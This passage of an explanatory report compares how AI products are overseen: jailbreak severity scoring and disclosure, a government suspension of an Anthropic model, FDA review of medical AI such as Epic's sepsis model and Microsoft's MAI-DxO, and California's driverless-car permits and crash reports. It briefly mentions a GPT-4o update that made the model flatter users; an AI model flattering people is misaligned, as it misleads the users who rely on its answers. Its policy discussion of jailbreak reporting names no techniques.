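By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably also be CJS-0, since weaker models could match it. Anthropic drafted the scale while defending itself over that finding, and its defense rested on the same measure that can end the scoring early. That doesn't make it a bad measure, and CNAS, which has no product to defend, independently proposed a similar one. CNAS also proposed considering universality, how many people could obtain the technique, and whether it works in a single exchange or throughout a long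 agent task.

Deciding who should do the scoring is more difficult. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several developers and assess the risk. Developers now mostly decide for themselves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that they listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of findings, set their own deadlines for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act at all. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release. Anthropic has since opened a program for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It says it will start on preliminary protections against the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

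By November, the industry had not agreed on a standard for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, was proposing a system modeled on CVSS, the scale that security staff use for ordinary software flaws. The system grades a jailbreak's capability gain, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, and closely resembles Anthropic's draft. It is still a proposal, and no government has committed to using such a score before ordering a suspension.

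### What a suspension means for a business

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, so few companies are likely to have depended on it. Security teams were affected more because some had been using Mythos models for two months. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using the models to find flaws and test defenses during a short period before attackers learned to make full use of similar models.

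The same order would do far more damage to a company that had used a model for a year. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. Its AI system settles 800, and staff handle the other 200. If a weaker model replaces it and settles only 600, staff face 400 claims a day, twice as many as they can handle. Twelve working days passed between the June order and Fable 5's return. In that time, the insurer would build up a backlog of 2,400 claims, or 9,600 if it had no replacement model.

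An availability guarantee may offer little protection against a model's suspension. A vendor that guarantees 99.9% availability can be offline for just under nine hours a year, while Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days. Such guarantees typically cover technical failures, and a vendor can hardly promise to keep a model available against a government order. Contracts can help maintain continuity in other ways, such as notice periods and help with moving to another model.

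The insurer could prepare by setting up a second model and testing it on real claims. The automatic fallback from Fable to Opus is meant for blocked requests, so if Fable is entirely unavailable, the insurer's own software has to send the work elsewhere. Instructions written for one model may also work badly with another, and staff would probably struggle to discover and fix this during an outage on a Friday evening.

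Customers may also need to know more about their own users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to check the nationality of people who use AI. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, each customer might have had to do the same within its own teams. Gloster warned that such a rule could split security teams, slow repairs and push people toward unofficial workarounds.

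A restored model may be a somewhat different product. Fable 5 came back with more blocks on coding, and subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic planned to charge them separately for all use after 7 July, then extended the deadline to 12 July. A company that had switched to another model in June would have had to repeat its tests before switching back.

A second vendor reduces the risk of losing access but doesn't remove it. Two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers at the same government's request. A company that wanted the strongest American models that week could have been unable to use either. A safer backup is an older model such as Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. The insurer would need to check regularly how many claims the older model can settle and how many extra staff would be needed to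 handle the rest.

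## Medical AI: clearance, planned updates and recalls

OpenAI could reverse the update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days because no regulator had to agree to the change. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually has to authorize an AI image reader before a company can sell it to American hospitals, and again before the company makes any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. But much of the software that doctors and patients now use never goes through this review.

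### Clearance for a stated use

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A device's route to market depends mainly on its risk and on whether a similar product already exists.

| Route | Typical device | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, similar to an existing product | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale |
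| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, but a new kind of product | General rules, plus any special controls, make this kind of device reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Scientific evidence that this particular device is safe and effective |

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, nearly all of them cleared through the 510(k) route. For software that reads medical images, the main evidence is often a test on stored scans for which specialists have agreed on the right answers. The company rarely has to show that patients did better because their doctors used the software.

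Special controls are requirements specific to one type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two new orders that set them, one for software that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation and one for software that analyzes images from a swallowed camera. The controls for the camera software address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The FDA first applied both classifications in December 2023 but took almost three years to write them into its regulations.

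Each authorization covers a stated use. Suppose the FDA clears software to flag possible collapsed lungs on adult chest X-rays so that a radiologist looks at those images first. The model may also recognize pneumonia and broken ribs, but the company can't market it for either, or tell hospitals that unflagged images don't need a radiologist. These capabilities are held back, like Fable 5's blocked skills, but here the company must give a regulator evidence before releasing them.

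### Clinical software and chatbots outside the review

Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains the four conditions that a product must meet:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous glucose reading.
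- It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave only one recommendation as a device. Critics said this went beyond the law and held back useful products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. The agency's examples show that small differences in a product can still affect whether it enforces those rules.

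| Task | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees the software as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Radiology | Summarizes the radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyzes the image itself |
| Infection | Suggests an antibiotic from symptoms and past treatment | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
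| Lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death within 90 days and a year of surgery | Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |

An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a medical device even if it uses only ordinary medical records, because a doctor in a hurry can't check the software's reasoning. The FDA cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

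Whether software counts as a medical device also depends on what it discloses to doctors. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It counts as a device because doctors can't see which inputs it used, what drove the recommendation, or whether the training cases resemble their own patients. Its maker could presumably avoid review by explaining these things properly. This rewards openness, but it means the FDA doesn't check whether the explained recommendations are accurate. Doctors may also not review the basis of a recommendation even when they can.

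This exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients. An app that calculates a diabetic's insulin dose is a device, for example. But whether software is a device depends on what its maker intends it for, and companies that sell general-purpose chatbots mostly avoid review by not marketing them for diagnosis or treatment. A patient can still ask such a chatbot how much insulin to take and get an answer that no regulator has tested.

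National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that under a policy revised in January, the FDA also won't focus on general wellness products that measure things such as blood glucose. Software that only handles paperwork is generally outside device law. Consumer law can still apply, as it did in Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarizes hospital records.

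The FDA issued both January documents without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of that size. They quote its commissioner at the time, who said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

### How a planned update works

An AI device can improve if its maker retrains it on new data, but a full FDA submission for every retraining would be slow. Since 2022 the law has allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, a description of the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their likely effects. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the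 maker can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one.

In the example of the X-ray reader, the cleared version finds 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 8% of other images, but its data included few images from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. The company might proceed as follows.

1. It describes the change narrowly. It will retrain the model with more images from portable scanners, leaving the stated use and the patients the same.
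2. It sets the tests. The new version must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs overall and 85% on portable scanners, and wrongly flag no more than 10% of other images. The test images must come from hospitals that supplied no training data.
3. It assesses the risks. Learning from portable images could make the model worse on ordinary ones, or lead it to treat the scanner type itself as a sign of disease.
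4. The FDA reviews the plan and may ask for stricter tests before authorizing it.
5. The company retrains the model and runs the tests. If the new version fails any of them, hospitals keep the old one.
6. If it passes, the company records the results, releases the update and tells users what has changed.

Suppose the first retrained version fails and the company tries again with more data.

| Test | Required | First attempt | Second attempt |
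|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found, all scanners | At least 90% | 372 of 400 (93%) | 376 of 400 (94%) |
| Collapsed lungs found, portable scanners | At least 85% | 48 of 60 (80%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Other images wrongly flagged | At most 10% | 144 of 1,600 (9%) | 152 of 1,600 (9.5%) |
| Result | | Fail | Pass |

The first attempt beats the cleared version overall but still fails because its results on portable scanners are weak. The second attempt needs fresh test images, because if the company kept retraining and testing on the same 60 portable images, it would eventually pass by luck. Even the second result leaves some doubt. With only 60 images, the true rate could be as low as about 82%, so a careful reviewer would ask for more images.

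Users will notice even a successful update. In a hospital that takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month, 100 of which show a collapsed lung, the new version finds about four more collapsed lungs and wrongly flags about 150 more images. That may be a good tradeoff, but radiologists need to know why their queue has grown. The FDA recommends that the labeling say the product has an update plan, and that makers revise the labeling when they change the product. OpenAI gave its customers no comparable warning when it changed GPT-4o.

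A plan doesn't cover every improvement. Using the reader on children or letting it report normal X-rays without a radiologist would change its stated use, so the company would normally need a new submission. A plan also works best when the device maker controls the model. If a company builds its product on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, it can't describe retraining that the model's developer will carry out, and the developer may retire the version the FDA reviewed.

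### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure in medical AI, a model for predicting sepsis, shows that a test on the developer's own data can be badly misleading. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt antibiotics can save lives. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although the FDA had never reviewed it.

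Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). They measured how well the model's scores separated patients with and without sepsis using the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

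They also counted how many patients would have triggered an alert at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and still flagged 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Doctors already knew about many of those cases. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so one flagged stay in 38 produced a useful alert.

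Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. That is a reasonable point about the threshold, but changing it wouldn't change the area under the curve. A more likely explanation for the gap is that the model used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. Consistent with this, a later study from the same university by Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model did hardly better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

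Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The news site STAT reported that the company adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders, and recommended that each hospital train it on its own patients before use. The Michigan figures therefore don't describe the current version, and local training makes a single national accuracy figure even less useful to a buyer. Under the FDA's current guidance, software that detects sepsis and alerts staff is a medical device. The agency authorized another company's AI sepsis test in 2024.

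### Recalls and monitoring in hospitals

FDA review doesn't prevent all such failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

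A software recall is often a correction, such as an update that fixes a wrong calculation, rather than a return of the product by the hospital. The 182 recalls are therefore also a count of faults that somebody found and reported.

Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning a test of performance on patients or their data. Lee and colleagues found that devices without it tended to have more recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly could be one reason. Large companies also sell to more hospitals, so users have more chances to find a fault, and some recalls may have concerned the scanner rather than the AI in it. The study supports asking for more testing before sale, but it can't show how many recalls that testing would have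 prevented.

The other 890 devices had no recall, which could mean that they work well or that nobody has checked. In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, 65% used AI or other predictive models (Nong et al., 2025). Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to test. In a federal analysis of the 2024 survey, about 80% of hospitals that used predictive AI reported some evaluation after introducing it. The two analyses define evaluation differently, so the difference between their figures isn't clear evidence of a trend. Hospitals also reported on their own practices, and a yearly look at a dashboard might count the same as a careful study.

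Hospitals also build their own models, and it is less clear who should check those. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, that Congress write rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. These rules would be separate from those for commercial devices.

A single hospital may see too few cases to notice that a device has become worse. Suppose an X-ray reader's detection rate falls from 90% to 80% after a hospital buys new scanners. If the hospital sees 50 collapsed lungs a year, the device will miss about ten instead of five. Even at the old rate, it would miss ten or more by chance in about one year out of 40, so the hospital would need a full year of results to suspect a problem. If the same fault affected 100 such hospitals and the manufacturer pooled their data,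 the manufacturer would see misses rise from about 42 a month to 83.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups want responsibility for AI devices to lie mainly with the companies that make them, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools. But the manufacturer of a device that flags possible collapsed lungs doesn't know which patients actually had one unless hospitals tell it. The EU AI Act's monitoring rules raise the same problem, because they require AI companies to collect performance data that their customers hold.

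### Microsoft's diagnostic system

On 22 October 2026 the journal Science published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that directs several AI agents as if they were a panel of doctors. One might propose diagnoses while another looks for the most useful next test. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The system, or a human doctor, began each case with a short description and had to ask a separate AI model for anything else, such as a detail of the patient's history or a blood test result. The researchers also added up the cost of the visits and tests.

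MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right and 80% of a separate set of emergency cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). According to a Korean report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), the doctors got 22% of the journal's cases right without reference materials, 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 47% of the emergency cases.

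These gaps are much too large to be due to chance. The exercise is also harder than a multiple-choice exam, because the system had to decide what to ask. The results may understate what is possible. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by the time the study appeared.

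The comparison with doctors is less informative. As Сизов points out, the doctors were generalists working alone, while a hospital would normally send such cases to specialists or a team. The study shows that MAI-DxO does better on these cases than a generalist with a search engine. This could matter a great deal in a town with no specialists, but it doesn't show that the system is better than the care patients receive at a large hospital.

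The cases also differ from everyday practice because the journal picks unusual ones that somebody eventually solved, whereas most patients with a headache don't have a rare disease. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a particular rare condition, and a system finds every case but wrongly suggests it for 2% of other patients. For each real case, about 20 people without the condition would be told they might have it, and some would undergo risky tests. A set made up only of hard cases can't measure how often this would happen. Simulated patients also don't forget symptoms, refuse scans or get worse while waiting for results.

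EconoTimes notes that the simulation didn't establish patient outcomes. To do that, researchers would normally test the system on the records of ordinary patients, then run it alongside doctors without showing them its advice, and compare that advice with what happened. They would let doctors use it only after those steps, ideally in a randomized trial that measures missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and deaths. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

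Testing of other medical AI has gone further. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarizes a separate Science study in which o1, an older OpenAI model, outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases. It recommends using such models only as an aid until prospective studies have been done. In breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and did 44% fewer readings.

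Under the FDA's current guidance, a hospital might be able to buy a system like MAI-DxO before anyone has produced such evidence. The agency says it won't enforce device rules against software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, if the doctor can review the reasoning. A version that read scans or advised on urgent emergency cases would still be a device.

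### Too slow, or too little evidence

The FDA hasn't yet decided how to review products based on generative AI, which can answer the same question differently each time. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper states that it is not guidance and doesn't change policy, so the existing rules still apply as of December 2026.

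*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an approach in which the FDA would rate a product's risk on two scales: how independently it acts, from offering information to working without supervision, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The review would borrow from how doctors qualify, starting with standard tests of the product's knowledge and safety. The company would then confirm the results under clinical conditions, for example by running the product silently alongside doctors. After release, the company might repeat the tests regularly and have clinicians check samples of the product's output.

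The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has suggested this for other devices but been reluctant to do it. She also objects that the paper doesn't explain how a company should set pass marks for a product whose answers vary, which it would have to do before the tests could mean much.

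The proposals drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Businesses mostly worry about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, wants the FDA to make full use of change control plans so that improvements reach patients in time, according to 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*. MedTech Dive reports that patients asked for stronger reporting of problems after sale, while industry groups opposed monitoring requirements that would apply to every device.

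Delay does lead to deaths if a product works. The complaint is most convincing for updates, because a hospital may have to keep using a version that its maker knows how to improve, though change control plans already deal with much of that problem. It is weaker for first authorization, because a 510(k) application seldom requires a long trial and the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, excluding the time a company takes to answer questions. Even a few months can matter now that AI models improve so quickly, but a faster decision would not have made Epic's model better at detecting sepsis.

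The recall study and the Michigan evaluation give more support to the opposite complaint, that the FDA asks for too little evidence. A randomized trial for every image reader would be excessive, since a hospital can learn a lot by testing the product on a few thousand of its own past scans. Wong and colleagues needed only existing records to find that the sepsis model performed far worse than Epic had reported. Requiring this kind of test at several hospitals that had no part in developing the product would cost much less than a trial and would catch the largest errors before sale.

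More monitoring could justify earlier release for some products, but only if companies and hospitals do it. Industry asks for quick access while resisting universal monitoring, which is a hard position to sustain. A fair trade would make early authorization conditional on the maker collecting results from its customers, and the authorization would lapse if the data never arrived.

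## Self-driving cars: permits by stage and crash reports

California requires driverless car companies to keep reporting their crashes, breakdowns and mileage to the state, and a company that doesn't can lose its permit. Driving is a useful comparison for other AI products because regulators expand access one permit at a time, companies must report serious crashes, and anyone can compare the cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers.

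### California's permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules on 28 April, and some provisions took effect later in the year.

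| Stage | Who is at the wheel | What an ordinary passenger car needs first | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | Tests under controlled conditions, a safety case and $5 million in insurance or similar cover | None |
| Testing without a driver | Nobody, though remote staff can help | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, and an emergency line that staff answer within 30 seconds | None |
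| Deployment without a driver | Nobody | 50,000 miles of testing without a driver, an updated safety case, and data on crashes, hard braking and stranded cars | Only with a separate CPUC permit |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Each permit covers an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the car is supposed to drive itself. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the company must certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside that domain. To add a new type of road or a new area, or to raise the speed by more than 15 miles per hour, it needs new approval and normally another 25,000 miles of testing.

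In 2022, the CPUC gave General Motors' subsidiary Cruise California's first permit to charge for driverless rides. TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE* reports that the permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 miles per hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and never in heavy rain or fog. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, now has far wider permission. The DMV enlarged its area in November 2025, and the CPUC approved wider service in August 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that Waymo may now charge for driverless rides in 18 counties.

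Other companies are at earlier stages. According to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, Amazon's Zoox was still giving free rides in San Francisco in August 2026, the month it began charging passengers in Las Vegas.

### How the state restricts or suspends a permit

The DMV can now restrict a service instead of stopping it entirely. It can reduce the number of cars, exclude certain roads or weather, shorten the hours or require a person in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard, if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the cars are under an open federal recall of their driving system.

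A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate order, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV lifts it once the company has shown how it fixed the problem. Anthropic asked for roughly this kind of process after the order that took Fable 5 offline, when it had no published grounds to answer and no hearing date.

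Police have also been able to report a driverless car's traffic violations since July 2026. The company must pass each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. This gives the state evidence of dangerous driving that didn't end in a crash.

### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order. The order covers both driverless systems and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that a company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the outcome was serious, such as a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or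 cyclist. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash on the grounds that the system switched itself off just before impact.

NHTSA amended the order in 2025 to reduce paperwork. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the program but objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did little about companies that underreport. In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for three more years (*Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*). If NHTSA rescinds the order, California will still require companies to send the state reports that meet the June 2025 requirements.

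The federal reports count crashes but not miles driven, so a company that doubles its fleet may appear to have become more dangerous. California fills this gap for cars on its roads by requiring quarterly mileage reports.

### Tesla's 2016 video and its service today

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving itself from a house to the company's headquarters. The opening text said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and was doing nothing. Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, described how the company made the video when he testified in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023.

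Elluswamy said the car had followed a route that Tesla had mapped in 3D beforehand, which customers' cars could not do. Drivers had taken over during practice runs, and one car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. He said the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016, but viewers had no way to tell this from the video.

California bars manufacturers from advertising a car for sale or lease as autonomous unless the car meets the legal definition and the manufacturer holds the right permit. The ban also covers wording that would lead a reasonable buyer to think the car drives itself.

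Tesla's "Robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area has a person in the driver's seat. Electrek reported in August 2026 that Tesla operates it under a charter-party permit, the kind a limousine company holds, and quoted a CPUC official as saying that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service." Tesla therefore doesn't file the quarterly safety data that Waymo and Zoox must provide. In Austin, Texas, Tesla began offering some rides without an employee in the car in January 2026, so a video of one of those rides would be poor evidence of what a passenger in San Francisco will get.

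### Cruise's crash and its account of the crash

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her as well. After it stopped, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the car toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

A human driver started this crash, and a human driving the Cruise car might also have hit the pedestrian. The dragging was Cruise's failure, because its software didn't recognize that someone was under the car. The failure could be fixed, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision.

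Cruise's account of the crash did more damage to the company. Its staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video. The DMV later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played all of it. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to show the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Employees who knew about the dragging didn't mention it. Cruise also left it out of its first reports to NHTSA.

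On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty over the federal reports and a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV depended on Cruise for the video, the sensor data and an account of what happened. Once it doubted that account, it had little basis for judging whether the remaining cars were safe. Regulators of AI models depend on developers in the same way, because the developer or its customer holds the logs.

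### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the most evidence on driverless cars. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. The comparison gives extra weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

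| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

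The first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because careful driving can do little to prevent another driver from hitting the car from behind.

Waymo has an interest in these results, and its employees did most of the research. But the methods have passed peer review, the crash counts come from reports that the company must file with NHTSA, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. A separate study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury.

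The human figures are the weakest part of the comparison. Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars. The Swiss Re study found a 90% reduction in bodily injury claims when it compared Waymo with drivers of newer cars, so the age of the cars explains little. Nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, who would be harder to beat.

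Quartz (2026) reports another criticism, that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to compare, and Waymo's main cities get little snow. The comparison also pools every version of the software, so a fault in the latest update could take a long time to affect the average.

### Recalls and the freeway ban

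Waymo has had a series of recalls despite its crash record. A recall of driverless cars is usually a software update that the company sends to the fleet.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the repair had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was on all its cars.

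That timing shows the repair was incomplete, but the update may still have reduced violations. Waymo's fleet was growing and schools may have started watching for its cars, both of which could raise the number of recorded violations. To measure the update's effect, NHTSA would need the number of violations per stopped bus encountered, before and after it. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents wouldn't appear in its injury figures, even though a similar violation could kill a child.

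The second series of incidents happened on freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen such cases. It resumed the rides later in the year. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

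The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides in every other market, while its service on ordinary streets continued. Later that month it issued two recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of its cars.

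Waymo has cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes in earlier disputes, but that figure covers only surface streets, so it can't show whether the cars are safe on freeways. The DMV had seen the same dangerous behavior return after a repair, which was a better reason to act than a crash count. It gave no date for lifting the ban and wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

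### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) uses a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a company needs about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

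| Outcome | Human rate | Clean miles needed to show the cars do no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

The first two rates come from Waymo's human comparison group and the third is national, so it includes rural roads and freeways.

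A car as safe as a human driver would probably fail this test. At the human rate, about three people would die in 275 million miles, and the chance of no deaths would be 5%. A car with one-fifth that death rate would still have a 45% chance of at least one death.

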